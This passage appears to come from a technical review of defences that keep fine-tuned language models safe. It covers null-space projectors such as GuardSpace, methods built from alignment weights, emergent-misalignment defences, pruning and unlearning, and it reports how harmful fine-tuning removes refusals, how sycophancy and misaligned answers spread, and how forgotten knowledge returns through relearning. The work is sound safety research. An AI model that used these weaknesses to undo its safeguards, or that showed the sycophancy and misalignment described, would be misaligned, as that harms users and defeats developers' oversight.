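With a projector built from the usual prompts, GuardSpace had mixed results on other prompt collections. It scored 4.12 on OR-Bench, slightly below the original model's 5.04. On HEx-PHI, a set of clearly harmful requests, it scored 18.79, compared with 15.15 for the original model, 59.09 for LoRA and 12.73 for AsFT. But GuardSpace did better than AsFT on HEx-PHI when measured by attack success rate (3.33 per cent against 13.64 per cent), so the ranking of defences can depend on the judge.

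The fine-tuning tasks (maths, film-review sentiment, news classification and dialogue summaries) were also far from the protected subjects, so they don't test how much the projector slows learning on a related subject, such as toxicology or network security. The developers also didn't measure how often the fine-tuned model refuses harmless questions. They give only three examples of borderline requests, all of which the model handled sensibly.

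### Short training and weak comparisons

The harmful share never exceeded 20 per cent, so the experiments do not cover someone who trains only on harmful answers. Training was also short. Ten passes over 1,000 examples take 1,250 steps at the batch size of 8 used for the rival methods. In the earlier one-layer example, a projector that left 1 per cent of a prompt's energy unprotected delayed the forbidden answer by about 4,600 steps. Those steps don't correspond exactly to steps in a language model, but the example shows why a short run can't distinguish permanent protection from a long delay. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps.

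The comparison with replay is also weak. SafeInstr, the baseline that mixes safety examples into the training data, received only one safety example for every ten harmful ones. With 100 harmful examples, that is ten, while GuardSpace used 520 prompts to build its projector. SafeInstr's harmful score on maths was 17.6. In the study by Alssum and colleagues, the replay method DER kept the score at 2.3 after maths training with the same share of harmful data, although the starting model and judge were different. An advantage of GuardSpace is that it needs only harmful prompts, not refusals to train on, but these results don't show that it protects better than replay with ample safety examples.

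SABT adds examples of a model recovering from the start of a harmful answer and limits how far training can change the first few tokens of a reply. It also came close to GuardSpace on maths, with a harmful score of 4.0, or about one more unsafe answer in a test of 250, but its maths accuracy was lower, at 21.8 per cent. The gap in harmful scores was much wider on news classification, where SABT scored 14.0 and GuardSpace 2.4.

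GuardSpace has the advantage of needing little compute. Preparing the projector and starting adapter took 17 to 25 minutes per model on one or two GPUs, and the developers report no overhead during training or use. After fine-tuning on sentiment data with GuardSpace, Llama-2 scored 45.8 per cent on MMLU, compared with 46.1 for the original model and 42.5 after LoRA.

### Directions taken from the alignment weights

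Several rival defences need no harmful prompts. They compare an aligned model with the base model from which its developers made it, and treat the difference

V = W<sub>aligned</sub> − W<sub>base</sub>

as a guide to which changes are safe. Safe LoRA, from 2024, waits until fine-tuning has finished and then projects the adapter's updates in selected layers onto the subspace of V. SaLoRA (2025) works differently. It uses a small set of safety examples to build a fixed module that keeps the adapter's output at right angles to the model's original safety features.

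| Method | Source of the directions | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardSpace | Inputs from harmful prompts | Removes the adapter's response to those inputs | During training |
| SaLoRA | Features from safety examples | Keeps the adapter's output out of those features | During training |
| AsFT | Aligned minus base weights | Penalises movement in other directions | During training |
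| Safe LoRA | Aligned minus base weights | Removes movement in other directions from selected layers | After training |
| CSULoRA | Aligned minus base weights | Shrinks movement in other directions | After training |

GuardSpace forbids changes that affect the model's responses to harmful inputs, while the methods based on V favour changes that resemble the original alignment. These V-based methods don't distinguish between an update along V and one in the opposite direction. An update of exactly −V would turn the aligned model back into the base model, undoing all its safety training. But −V lies entirely in the subspace of V, so projecting the update onto that subspace would leave it unchanged, and a penalty on movement outside the subspace would be zero.

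Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AsFT* that harmful fine-tuning does not usually move a model along V. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples and measured the cosine between each weight change and V. The average was 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They also found that the model stayed safe over a much wider range when they moved its weights along V than when they moved them in the harmful direction. They call the safe region a "narrow safety basin".

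AsFT therefore penalises movement at right angles to V. It trains on

L = L<sub>task</sub> + λ‖ΔW − C<sub>V</sub>ΔW‖²,

where ΔW is the weight change, C<sub>V</sub> projects it onto the alignment direction, and λ is 1 by default. Like EWC, this discourages movement without forbidding it.

The cosines are weak support for treating everything perpendicular to V as harmful. Even in a single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, so the harmful updates are not unusually perpendicular to V. The much larger cosine given for random directions is the one that needs explaining. Useful updates are probably almost perpendicular to V too. If V counts as one direction per layer, the penalty applies to nearly the whole update and acts much like a general limit on how far the weights can move.

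AsFT still worked fairly well. After training on news classification with 20 per cent harmful data, its harmful score was 6.0, compared with 46.8 for ordinary fine-tuning and 20.0 for Safe LoRA. Averaged over five shares of harmful data from 0 to 20 per cent, its news accuracy was 83.8 per cent, slightly above the 83.3 of ordinary fine-tuning, while Safe LoRA's was 81.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that Safe LoRA loses accuracy because correcting layers separately after training disrupts how they work together. AsFT was much less effective on maths in the GuardSpace comparison, where its harmful score was 20.8 with 20 per cent harmful data.

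Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, also correct a finished adapter but shrink the suspect parts instead of deleting them. They find the main input and output directions of V, keeping enough to hold 95 per cent of its energy, and split the adapter's update into four blocks. One block lies in the alignment subspace on both the input and output sides, two lie in it on one side only, and one lies outside it on both sides. CSULoRA keeps the first block unchanged and multiplies each other block b by

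γ<sub>b</sub> = 1 / (1 + E<sub>b</sub>/E<sub>ref</sub>).

E<sub>b</sub> is the block's energy, and E<sub>ref</sub> is the energy of the first block plus 5 per cent of the total. CSULoRA shrinks a block more when it holds a larger share of the update's energy. Suppose the first block has an energy of 10, the two mixed blocks 20 each and the outside block 50. E<sub>ref</sub> is then 15, so CSULoRA keeps 43 per cent of each mixed block and 23 per cent of the outside block.

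The null-space constraint was tested on two small models with 20,000 training examples, 1,000 of them unsafe. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests the model did not refuse. The instruction score measures how well the model follows detailed instructions, the skill that the other 19,000 examples taught.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Llama-3.2-3B, instruction score | Gemma-3-4B, attack success | Gemma-3-4B, instruction score |
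|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

Safe LoRA restored refusals almost completely in one model but not at all in the other. SaLoRA left both models unsafe, and the GuardSpace paper dropped it from its comparison because it did worse than every other defence tried. SaLoRA has the same weakness as O-LoRA, because it restricts the adapter's output but not its input.

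CSULoRA's results are impressive, but the evaluation has two weaknesses. The test counts refusal phrases without checking whether the other answers are harmful. The experiments also lack a control that shrinks the whole adapter by an equal amount, so part of the benefit may come simply from making the update smaller. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that V may mix safety with other things the model learned during alignment, and that researchers have recently questioned whether safety has separate directions at all.

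### Unwanted traits other than lost refusals

Fine-tuning can also spread a narrow bad behaviour into unrelated areas, as in the emergent misalignment described earlier. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of preventing this, several of them from continual learning. They first trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep its answers on other subjects good. This was a clear test of whether training can teach something narrow without wider effects. Each method could use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the model's general behaviour.

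The best method was a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The model learns the new task but is penalised for changing its output probabilities on the 300 protected examples. Adding those examples to the training data prevented the misalignment only when they were weighted so heavily that the model learned less of the task. O-LoRA was ineffective.

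Azarbal and colleagues report that the KL penalty outperformed more sophisticated methods, including gradient projection. They made each task gradient perpendicular to the gradients on the protected examples before passing it to the optimiser. This approach has two of the weaknesses described earlier. Adam, if they used it, could partly undo the projection, and loss gradients provide little guidance on examples the model already handles well. GuardSpace avoids both problems because it uses layer inputs instead of loss gradients and applies its projector after the optimiser. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this simple form of gradient projection than against null-space constraints in general.

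Their second test concerned sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. They trained a small Gemma model, with about 2 billion weights, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The model became better at the maths but also more likely to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. Examples of the assistant correcting wrong divisors stopped the model from agreeing with them, but examples of it correcting users about other subjects did not. Results varied widely between runs.

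Safe LoRA also did badly on sycophancy. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that V, the difference between aligned and base weights, captures refusal but not necessarily resistance to sycophancy, and that alignment training may even have made models more sycophantic. If it did, a method that treats V as safe would protect that trait.

A toy task showed a similar dependence on examples. A Gemma model learned perfectly to assign colours to points on a plane by a rule that also depended on a trigger word from one of seven categories. Training it to swap two colours when the trigger word was about positive emotions then reduced its accuracy on every other category to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data restored the old rule for that word but barely helped elsewhere. Adding five words from one category also improved accuracy on categories absent from the training data.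 GuardSpace's jump in protection between 120 and 220 prompts may have a similar cause, since both results suggest that a defence needs a minimum variety of examples before it generalises.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five defences that a company offering fine-tuning could apply. Gradient projection was not one of them, but the results show what it would have to compete with:

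- A KL penalty, which they calculated on the new training data.
- LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's internal signals on that data.
- Persona vectors, which add an "evil" direction to the internal signals during training, so that the weights do not need to move that way themselves.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to be evil during training and drops the instruction afterwards.
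- Interleaving, which mixes ordinary helpful examples into the data.

Interleaving++, an improved version of interleaving, selects examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does. It leaves out refusals because too many of them made the model's ordinary answers less coherent. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two columns come from training on bad medical advice, and the last comes from training on a separate harmless task, arithmetic with swapped symbol meanings.

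| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Bad medical answers, as trained (%) | Swapped arithmetic correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| LDIFS | 20.2 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Persona vectors | 0.2 | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8 | 52.5 | 34.6 |
| Interleaving, 5% extra data | 4.4 | 52.0 | 28.5 |
| Interleaving++, 5% extra data | 1.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 |

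The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. Azarbal and colleagues applied their penalty to the protected examples, which lets the model change its answers on the new task. Kaczér and colleagues applied theirs to the new task itself, so it directly penalised any answer to which the original model gave a low probability. The effect on learning depends on the task, though, and the same penalty slightly improved learning of questions in Faroese.

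Interleaving++ reduced misalignment by 94 per cent on average across four data sets, and the model could still learn every task. Persona vectors reduced it by 97 per cent but failed badly in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. There, ordinary training raised a smaller model's maths accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent, while adding a strong persona vector reduced it to 38 per cent.

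Selected replay is therefore a strong, simple alternative to projection. Projection may also be less able to prevent emergent misalignment than the loss of refusals. Harmful requests form a fairly recognisable group of inputs, so GuardSpace can protect the directions they use and leave others free. But a misaligned model may give a disturbing answer to an everyday question about boredom or dinner. To prevent that, a projector would have to protect the model's responses to ordinary conversation, which probably share many more directions with what the developer wants to teach.

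## Whether harmful behaviour has directions of its own

A projector removes every change along the protected directions, whether that change would teach the model to write malware or to do long division. It can block harmful learning selectively only if useful learning mostly takes place in other directions. The more the harmful and useful directions overlap, the more useful learning the projector blocks, as the two-weight example showed.

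Springer and colleagues prove that if fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it would almost never overlap much with a small safety subspace, because a model has so many other directions. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals too often for its direction to be random, which suggests that useful learning and safety share at least some directions.

### The search for a safety subspace

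In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They used SVD to find the main directions of V, the difference between aligned and base weights that Safe LoRA also uses. The top k directions, which form the columns of U<sub>k</sub>, span a candidate safety subspace. Multiplying an update Δ by P<sub>k</sub> = U<sub>k</sub>U<sub>k</sub>ᵀ keeps only the part of Δ in that subspace, and multiplying by I − P<sub>k</sub> removes that part.

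They fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths examples and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. Another model scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. To see where each finished update lay, they calculated its energy-kept ratio,

‖P<sub>k</sub>Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

which is the share of the update's energy inside the candidate subspace. If safety had its own directions there, the harmful update should have had a higher ratio than the maths update. Instead, both ratios rose in proportion to the number of directions kept, just as they did for random directions.

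The candidate directions did affect behaviour more than random ones. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, keeping only the part of the maths update in the top quarter of directions raised accuracy from 47 to 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a random quarter. Doing the same with the harmful update raised harmfulness from 1.55 to 1.80, compared with 1.65 for a random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is sensitive to these directions in general, whatever it is trained to do. The Llama 2 7B results support this less clearly, because the top quarter produced 36 per cent of the full update's effect on harmfulness and a random quarter 10 per cent, while for maths the shares were 40 and 30 per cent.

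The next experiment used a mixture of 80 per cent maths and 20 per cent harmful examples to test whether removing the candidate directions would remove the harmful behaviour but preserve maths ability. Ponkshe and colleagues report that usefulness and harmfulness fell together. Removing candidate directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

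The table captions for this experiment describe the reverse operation, keeping the candidate directions and discarding the rest. The scores fit that description, since they approach those of the full update as the share of directions kept grows. They can still help show whether harmful behaviour has its own directions, because keeping directions that carried mainly harm would raise harmfulness without raising maths accuracy. The table below gives the results with half the directions kept.

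| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Candidate half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, maths (%) | 20 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness (1–5) | 1.74 | 3.08 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, maths (%) | 13 | 37 | 25 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness (1–5) | 2.80 | 3.60 | 3.05 | 3.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths (%) | 74 | 81 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness (1–5) | 1.30 | 1.96 | 1.60 | 1.48 |

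In both Llama models, the candidate half kept 50 per cent of the maths gain but only about 31 per cent of the added harm. Random directions did equally well in Llama 2, so the benefit probably came from making the update smaller. In Qwen2.5 7B, the candidate half kept only a seventh of the maths gain but nearly half of the added harm.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Keeping 99 per cent of the directions should barely change the update, yet Qwen2.5 7B's harmfulness score was 1.67 instead of 1.96. The overall pattern is more reliable, because Ponkshe and colleagues also found it when they projected single layers of one model and when they aligned another with direct preference optimisation.

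### Which updates overlap

Safety might still have directions outside the candidate subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared whole updates with one another. For each update they took the smallest set of main directions that held a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q<sub>1</sub> and Q<sub>2</sub> are the k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> directions of two updates, their subspace overlap is

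‖Q<sub>1</sub>ᵀQ<sub>2</sub>‖² / min(k<sub>1</sub>, k<sub>2</sub>).

The overlap is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. In a space of 100 dimensions, two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, while two random planes have an average overlap of 0.02.

Although harmful fine-tuning undoes alignment, the harmful and safety updates were not the pair that shared the most directions in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates often overlapped most, but in models that Ponkshe and colleagues had trained only on safe answers, the useful and safety updates did.

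Part of this may come from the experimental design. The maths and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same optimiser and settings, whereas the alignment update covers a much longer process starting from the base model. Comparing two harmless subjects, such as maths and translation, would show how much overlap to expect from a shared starting point. The models trained on safe answers are also a weak test, because they were hardly safe. The Llama 2 7B version scored 3.54 for harmfulness, against 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the aligned one.

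The last experiment examined internal signals, which matter more for null-space methods. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 from each of two harmful collections through the models. The signals overlapped more than they would by chance, and in some cases a harmful collection overlapped more with maths than with the other harmful collection.

A model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones even when their signals overlap, but blocking updates from the harmful prompts can then also block much of the learning from harmless ones. For example, if a harmful prompt produces the signal (5, 1) and a harmless one produces (5, −1), the sign of the second number tells them apart. However, the squared cosine between the signals is 0.85, so a projector that protected the first would remove 85 per cent of the energy of any update from the harmless prompt.

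This also explains why the result is consistent with earlier work that found a single direction in a model's internal signals that controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist, but argue that a direction that works at one layer of one fixed model may still affect other behaviour and may not survive fine-tuning.

### Why null-space guards can still work

These results count most directly against methods such as Safe LoRA, which take their directions from V. They are less relevant to GuardSpace, the null-space method described in the previous section.

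One reason is that the two projections act on different sides of the weight matrix. P<sub>k</sub>Δ restricts the directions in which a layer's output can change, whereas GuardSpace restricts which inputs the update responds to. A maths problem and a request for malware may change a layer's output in the same directions but give the layer partly different inputs.

Ponkshe and colleagues projected updates after training had finished, so further training could not make up for what the projection removed. In the earlier two-weight example, one projected step fell short of the new output, but further steps made up the difference. Their method therefore overstates how much projection during training would reduce useful learning. It may also understate the risk of harmful behaviour returning, because continued training on harmful answers can compensate in the same way.

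GuardSpace also has the more modest aim of keeping responses to harmful prompts fixed while leaving enough room for the new task. It doesn't need directions that are used only for safety to do this. If the new task needs some of the protected directions, the overlap slows learning without weakening the protection.

The narrow range of harmfulness scores is a weaker explanation for the candidate directions' limited selectivity. In Qwen2.5 7B, the mixed data raised harmfulness by 0.66 points, about a sixth of the scale, so a projection had little to remove. But in Llama 2 7B harmfulness rose twice as much, and the candidate directions were no more selective.

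Together, the differences in side, timing and aim are enough to reconcile the two sets of results. In the GuardSpace experiments, Safe LoRA protected refusals far less well than GuardSpace did, which supports this explanation.

### Weights that refusals and harmful answers depend on

The clearest evidence that safety and usefulness are partly separate comes from pruning, in which researchers set chosen weights to zero and measure what the model can no longer do.

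Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusals in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight by

|W<sub>ij</sub> · ∂L/∂W<sub>ij</sub>|,

which estimates how much the loss on a set of refusals would change if that weight were zero. Removing the top-scoring weights destroyed refusals in the 7-billion-weight model, but also cut its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 58 to about 35 per cent. They then spared the weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. Removing under 3 per cent of all weights now made the model comply with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, while average accuracy stayed above 50 per cent. The most important weights for refusal are therefore shared with general ability, but enough others are separate to switch refusals off.

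Freezing the important weights did not protect refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the model complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests. With about two-thirds of the weights frozen, chosen by their safety scores, it still complied with 89 per cent. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

Freezing weights is a weaker constraint than projection. If a refusal depends on the output for the input (1, 1) and only the first weight is frozen, fine-tuning can still change that output through the second. Projection would let the second weight change only if the first changed by an equal amount in the opposite direction.

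Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked instead for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once nothing makes it refuse. They kept the sign of the score to select only weights whose removal would make harmful answers less likely, and again spared those that mattered for ordinary instructions. Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to reduce harmful answers. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

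To check that the pruned models were not simply refusing more, the researchers used separate pruning to disable refusals and began each answer with a harmful opening. The table shows how far pruning could reduce harmfulness under these conditions while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most 5 points.

| Model | Reduction in harmfulness (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 95 |
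| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no explicit safety training | 12 |
| OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 39 |
| OLMo-3-7B after preference training | 83 |
| OLMo-3-7B after reinforcement learning | 73 |

The OLMo versions are successive stages of one model, and most of the separation appeared at the preference stage. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training makes harmful answers depend on a smaller, more separate set of weights, but note that only a controlled experiment could rule out other effects of the extra training.

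Harmfulness was also easier to separate from usefulness in larger Qwen2.5 models. Separation failed in the model with 1.5 billion weights, succeeded only with a significant trade-off at 7 billion, and worked best at 14 and 32 billion. All five models in the study by Ponkshe and colleagues had 7 billion weights or fewer, so results for larger models might be more encouraging.

The separate weights seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Pruning weights identified using only malware requests also greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. But the pruning affected permitted subjects close to forbidden ones too. The pruned Llama model refused 70 per cent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2 per cent.

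Pruning partly protected against relearning. After fine-tuning on the ordinary instructions in Dolly, the pruned Llama model scored 0.04 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the unpruned one scored 0.30. The gap was much smaller for the largest Qwen model, which scored 0.15 with pruning and 0.22 without. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, although some had the right form but little usable content. So even if a behaviour depends on a few separate weights at first, later training may rebuild it in others.

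Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern in emergent misalignment. They used one narrow kind of bad advice to identify a small set of weights, then pruned those weights before fine-tuning. The models still learned the bad advice but spread it less to other subjects. This usually held even when the fine-tuning used a different kind of bad advice. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers did not have this effect, so the two problems probably need separate protection.

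### Learning to refuse without losing other abilities

Two methods test whether safety has directions of its own by projecting safety updates away from the directions that general abilities use. If safety and general ability shared all their directions, a model could not learn to refuse under this projection.

Sun and colleagues used OGPSA to compare refresh rates, with a projector built from two average gradients. The table shows results after supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training on safety data, and higher values are better throughout.

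| Model and training | Safety (StrongReject) | Factual questions (SimpleQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 0.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OGPSA | 97.1 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 56.6 | 1.9 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
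| Llama-3.1-8B, OGPSA | 94.5 | 3.3 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

OGPSA kept most of the safety gain and prevented much of the damage, except to Qwen's general knowledge. But this is weak evidence for separate directions, because removing two directions from billions leaves safety training almost unrestricted. Sun and colleagues also tried GPM, which protects many more directions, in the supervised stage on Qwen, and safety training still made most of its gains. GPM scored 86.7 for safety and 61.9 for following instructions, compared with 87.4 and 63.0 for OGPSA and 90.5 and 57.3 without projection.

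*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced NSPO, a null-space method that gives stronger evidence. NSPO is nearly the reverse of GuardSpace, because it builds the null space from 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code, and confines safety training to that space. The training is reinforcement learning, with rewards from a safety classifier.

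| Measure (%) | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| Successful attacks, SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| School maths accuracy | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| Programming accuracy | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Instruction-following win rate | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

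Both models became much safer with little loss of ability, so much of refusal can be learned in directions that maths and programming leave almost unused. The separation is only partial. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples used to build the projector from 500 to 2,000, general abilities improved but safety declined, because fewer free directions remained. The results also describe models straight after safety training, so they show only that refusals can be learned in mostly separate directions. Keeping them there during later fine-tuning is harder.

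Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, argue that LoRA achieves such a separation without a projector. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA only on jailbreak prompts and safe replies. The success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 40.1 to 7.8 per cent, while maths accuracy fell only from 71.2 to 70.2 per cent. Full fine-tuning on the same data reduced maths accuracy to 60.4 per cent. They report that the LoRA update was largely perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights, more so than updates from training on code or finance.

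Other abilities may decline more. Sun and colleagues found that supervised safety training with LoRA cut Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score from 67.3 to 51.2, a larger drop than full fine-tuning caused. Mou and colleagues did not use that benchmark in their main comparison. An update nearly perpendicular to the original weights can still change how often a model refuses or ignores an instruction.

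### Refusals and bodies of knowledge

Most of this evidence for separation concerns whether a model refuses or complies, and that behaviour may occupy unusually few directions. A model can decline requests about fraud, malware and poison in nearly the same words. It needs some signal that a request is harmful and a way to turn that into a refusal, but the refusal doesn't depend on the details of each subject.

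Unlearning dual-use topics is a harder test for projection than preserving refusals, because harmful and legitimate work can draw on the same knowledge. For example, someone designing a vaccine and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous both need to know how viruses enter cells and evade immunity.

Orgad and colleagues provide some support for the distinction. When they used the same pruning method to remove the weights behind trivia answers, factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly together. They found no small set of weights that held only facts, though a narrow subject such as virology might be easier to isolate than trivia, which covers far more subjects. Models pruned to remove harmful answers could also still explain why a harmful request was dangerous, which suggests that the pruning left much of the knowledge in place.

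Suppose a forbidden virology question has 90 per cent of its energy in directions that permitted virology also uses, and 10 per cent in directions that it does not. The model can rely on the 10 per cent to refuse, because it only has to recognise the question. Answering also depends on the shared 90 per cent, and protecting those directions too would leave little room for learning permitted virology.

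## Projection in unlearning methods and their resistance to relearning

Many unlearning methods use projection, but mostly to limit side effects. They project the unlearning update away from the inputs of the retain set, so that removing knowledge of virology does not also remove knowledge of arithmetic. Only a few methods constrain the updates made after unlearning, which is what would keep forgotten material from returning.

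A method can protect retained knowledge perfectly and still offer no resistance to relearning. For example, a layer with weights (0, 1.67) outputs 0 for a retained input (1, 0) and 1 for a forbidden input (0.8, 0.6). A projector that protects the retained input lets only the second weight change, and unlearning lowers that weight to 0. The forbidden output is then 0 and the retained output is unchanged, so the method would score perfectly on both the forget set and the retain set.

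If someone then fine-tunes the layer on the forbidden answer at a learning rate of 0.1, its output comes within 1 per cent of that answer in 44 steps, just as it would if no projector had ever been used. Keeping the projector on during fine-tuning would slow this to 126 steps but not prevent it. If a weight change has no effect on the retained inputs, neither does its reverse, so a projector that allows the unlearning also allows it to be reversed. Blocking relearning requires a different projector, built from the forbidden input.

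### Keeping unlearning away from retained knowledge

Hoang and colleagues introduced projected-gradient unlearning for image classifiers in 2024. Their method finds the directions that matter for the retained data, much as GPM does for old tasks, and removes them from each unlearning step. They judged the result by how closely it resembled a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data. That comparison does not measure how quickly the model would relearn the forgotten data with further training.

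Other methods work with gradients instead of layer inputs. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) describes OrthoGrad as computing a gradient for each example in a sample of retained data, then making the unlearning update perpendicular to all of these gradients. A simpler version uses one average gradient. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that one such step changes the retain loss only to second order, just as an OGD step changes old outputs only to second order. This result does not involve the forget loss, so it gives no assurance that the forgetting will last.

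However, sparing shared knowledge may make forgetting more durable. An unlearning step can make an answer about a virus less likely by weakening either the fact itself or the model's processing of the ordinary words in the question. In the second case, later training on harmless biology would repair that processing and restore the answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) therefore removes the most common directions from a layer's signals before computing the unlearning update. If a forbidden prompt produces the signal (5, 1) and the first number reflects general language, CIR sets that number to 0, and the update changes only the weight applied to the second.

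This reasoning applies to benign fine-tuning but less well to direct relearning. Sondej and Yang do measure success by resistance to relearning, and they describe CIR's unlearning as robust. They also point out that the probability of a harmful answer can keep falling during unlearning without the forgetting becoming more robust.

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NSRU, which builds the constraint into a LoRA adapter. NSRU has the same form as GuardSpace but the opposite purpose. GuardSpace's adapter is designed to have no effect on harmful prompts, so that refusals are preserved, while NSRU's is designed to have no effect on retained prompts, so that it can change the answers to forbidden ones. Training teaches the model a safe reply to each forbidden question, lowers the probability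 of the original answer and rehearses the retain set.

On zephyr-7b-beta, NSRU cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.6 to 27.3 per cent, close to guessing, while MMLU fell only from 57.7 to 56.5. The rival methods scored far lower on MMLU. RMU scored 23.0 even though its developers designed it to preserve general ability, so the baselines may have had unsuitable settings. An ablation on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more informative. Its scores all run from 0 to 1. Extraction strength measures how much of the forgotten answers the model can still complete, and utility combines several tests of retained and general knowledge.

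| Version | Extraction strength | Match with retained answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.626 |
| NSRU | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.686 |
| Without the projector | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.612 |
| Without rehearsing the retain set | 0.000 | 0.297 | 0.000 |
| Without lowering the original answers' probability | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.627 |

NSRU's projector improved retention but made no difference to forgetting. It could not preserve the model's abilities by itself, since utility fell to zero without rehearsal. One likely reason is that NSRU records the signal at only one token of each retained example and protects at most 128 of a layer's 4,096 input directions, which leaves most of the model's normal activity unprotected.

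Ju and colleagues tested NSRU with altered questions but did not test relearning, which would change the weights. Biology accuracy stayed below 25 per cent when they translated the WMDP questions into three languages, and rose to at most 26.6 per cent when they wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts. NSRU also leaves all the original weights in place beneath the adapter, so subtracting the adapter would restore the knowledge at once.

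*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) edits a few weight matrices directly. It collects a layer's outputs for the forbidden facts and multiplies the weights by a projector that removes those output directions. It also steers the forbidden inputs towards a neutral output, such as an end-of-text token. If a forbidden fact used to produce the output (1, 0), the edited layer cannot produce any output in the first direction, for that fact or for any other input. The removal is thorough when the edit is made, but later training can rebuild the missing weights.

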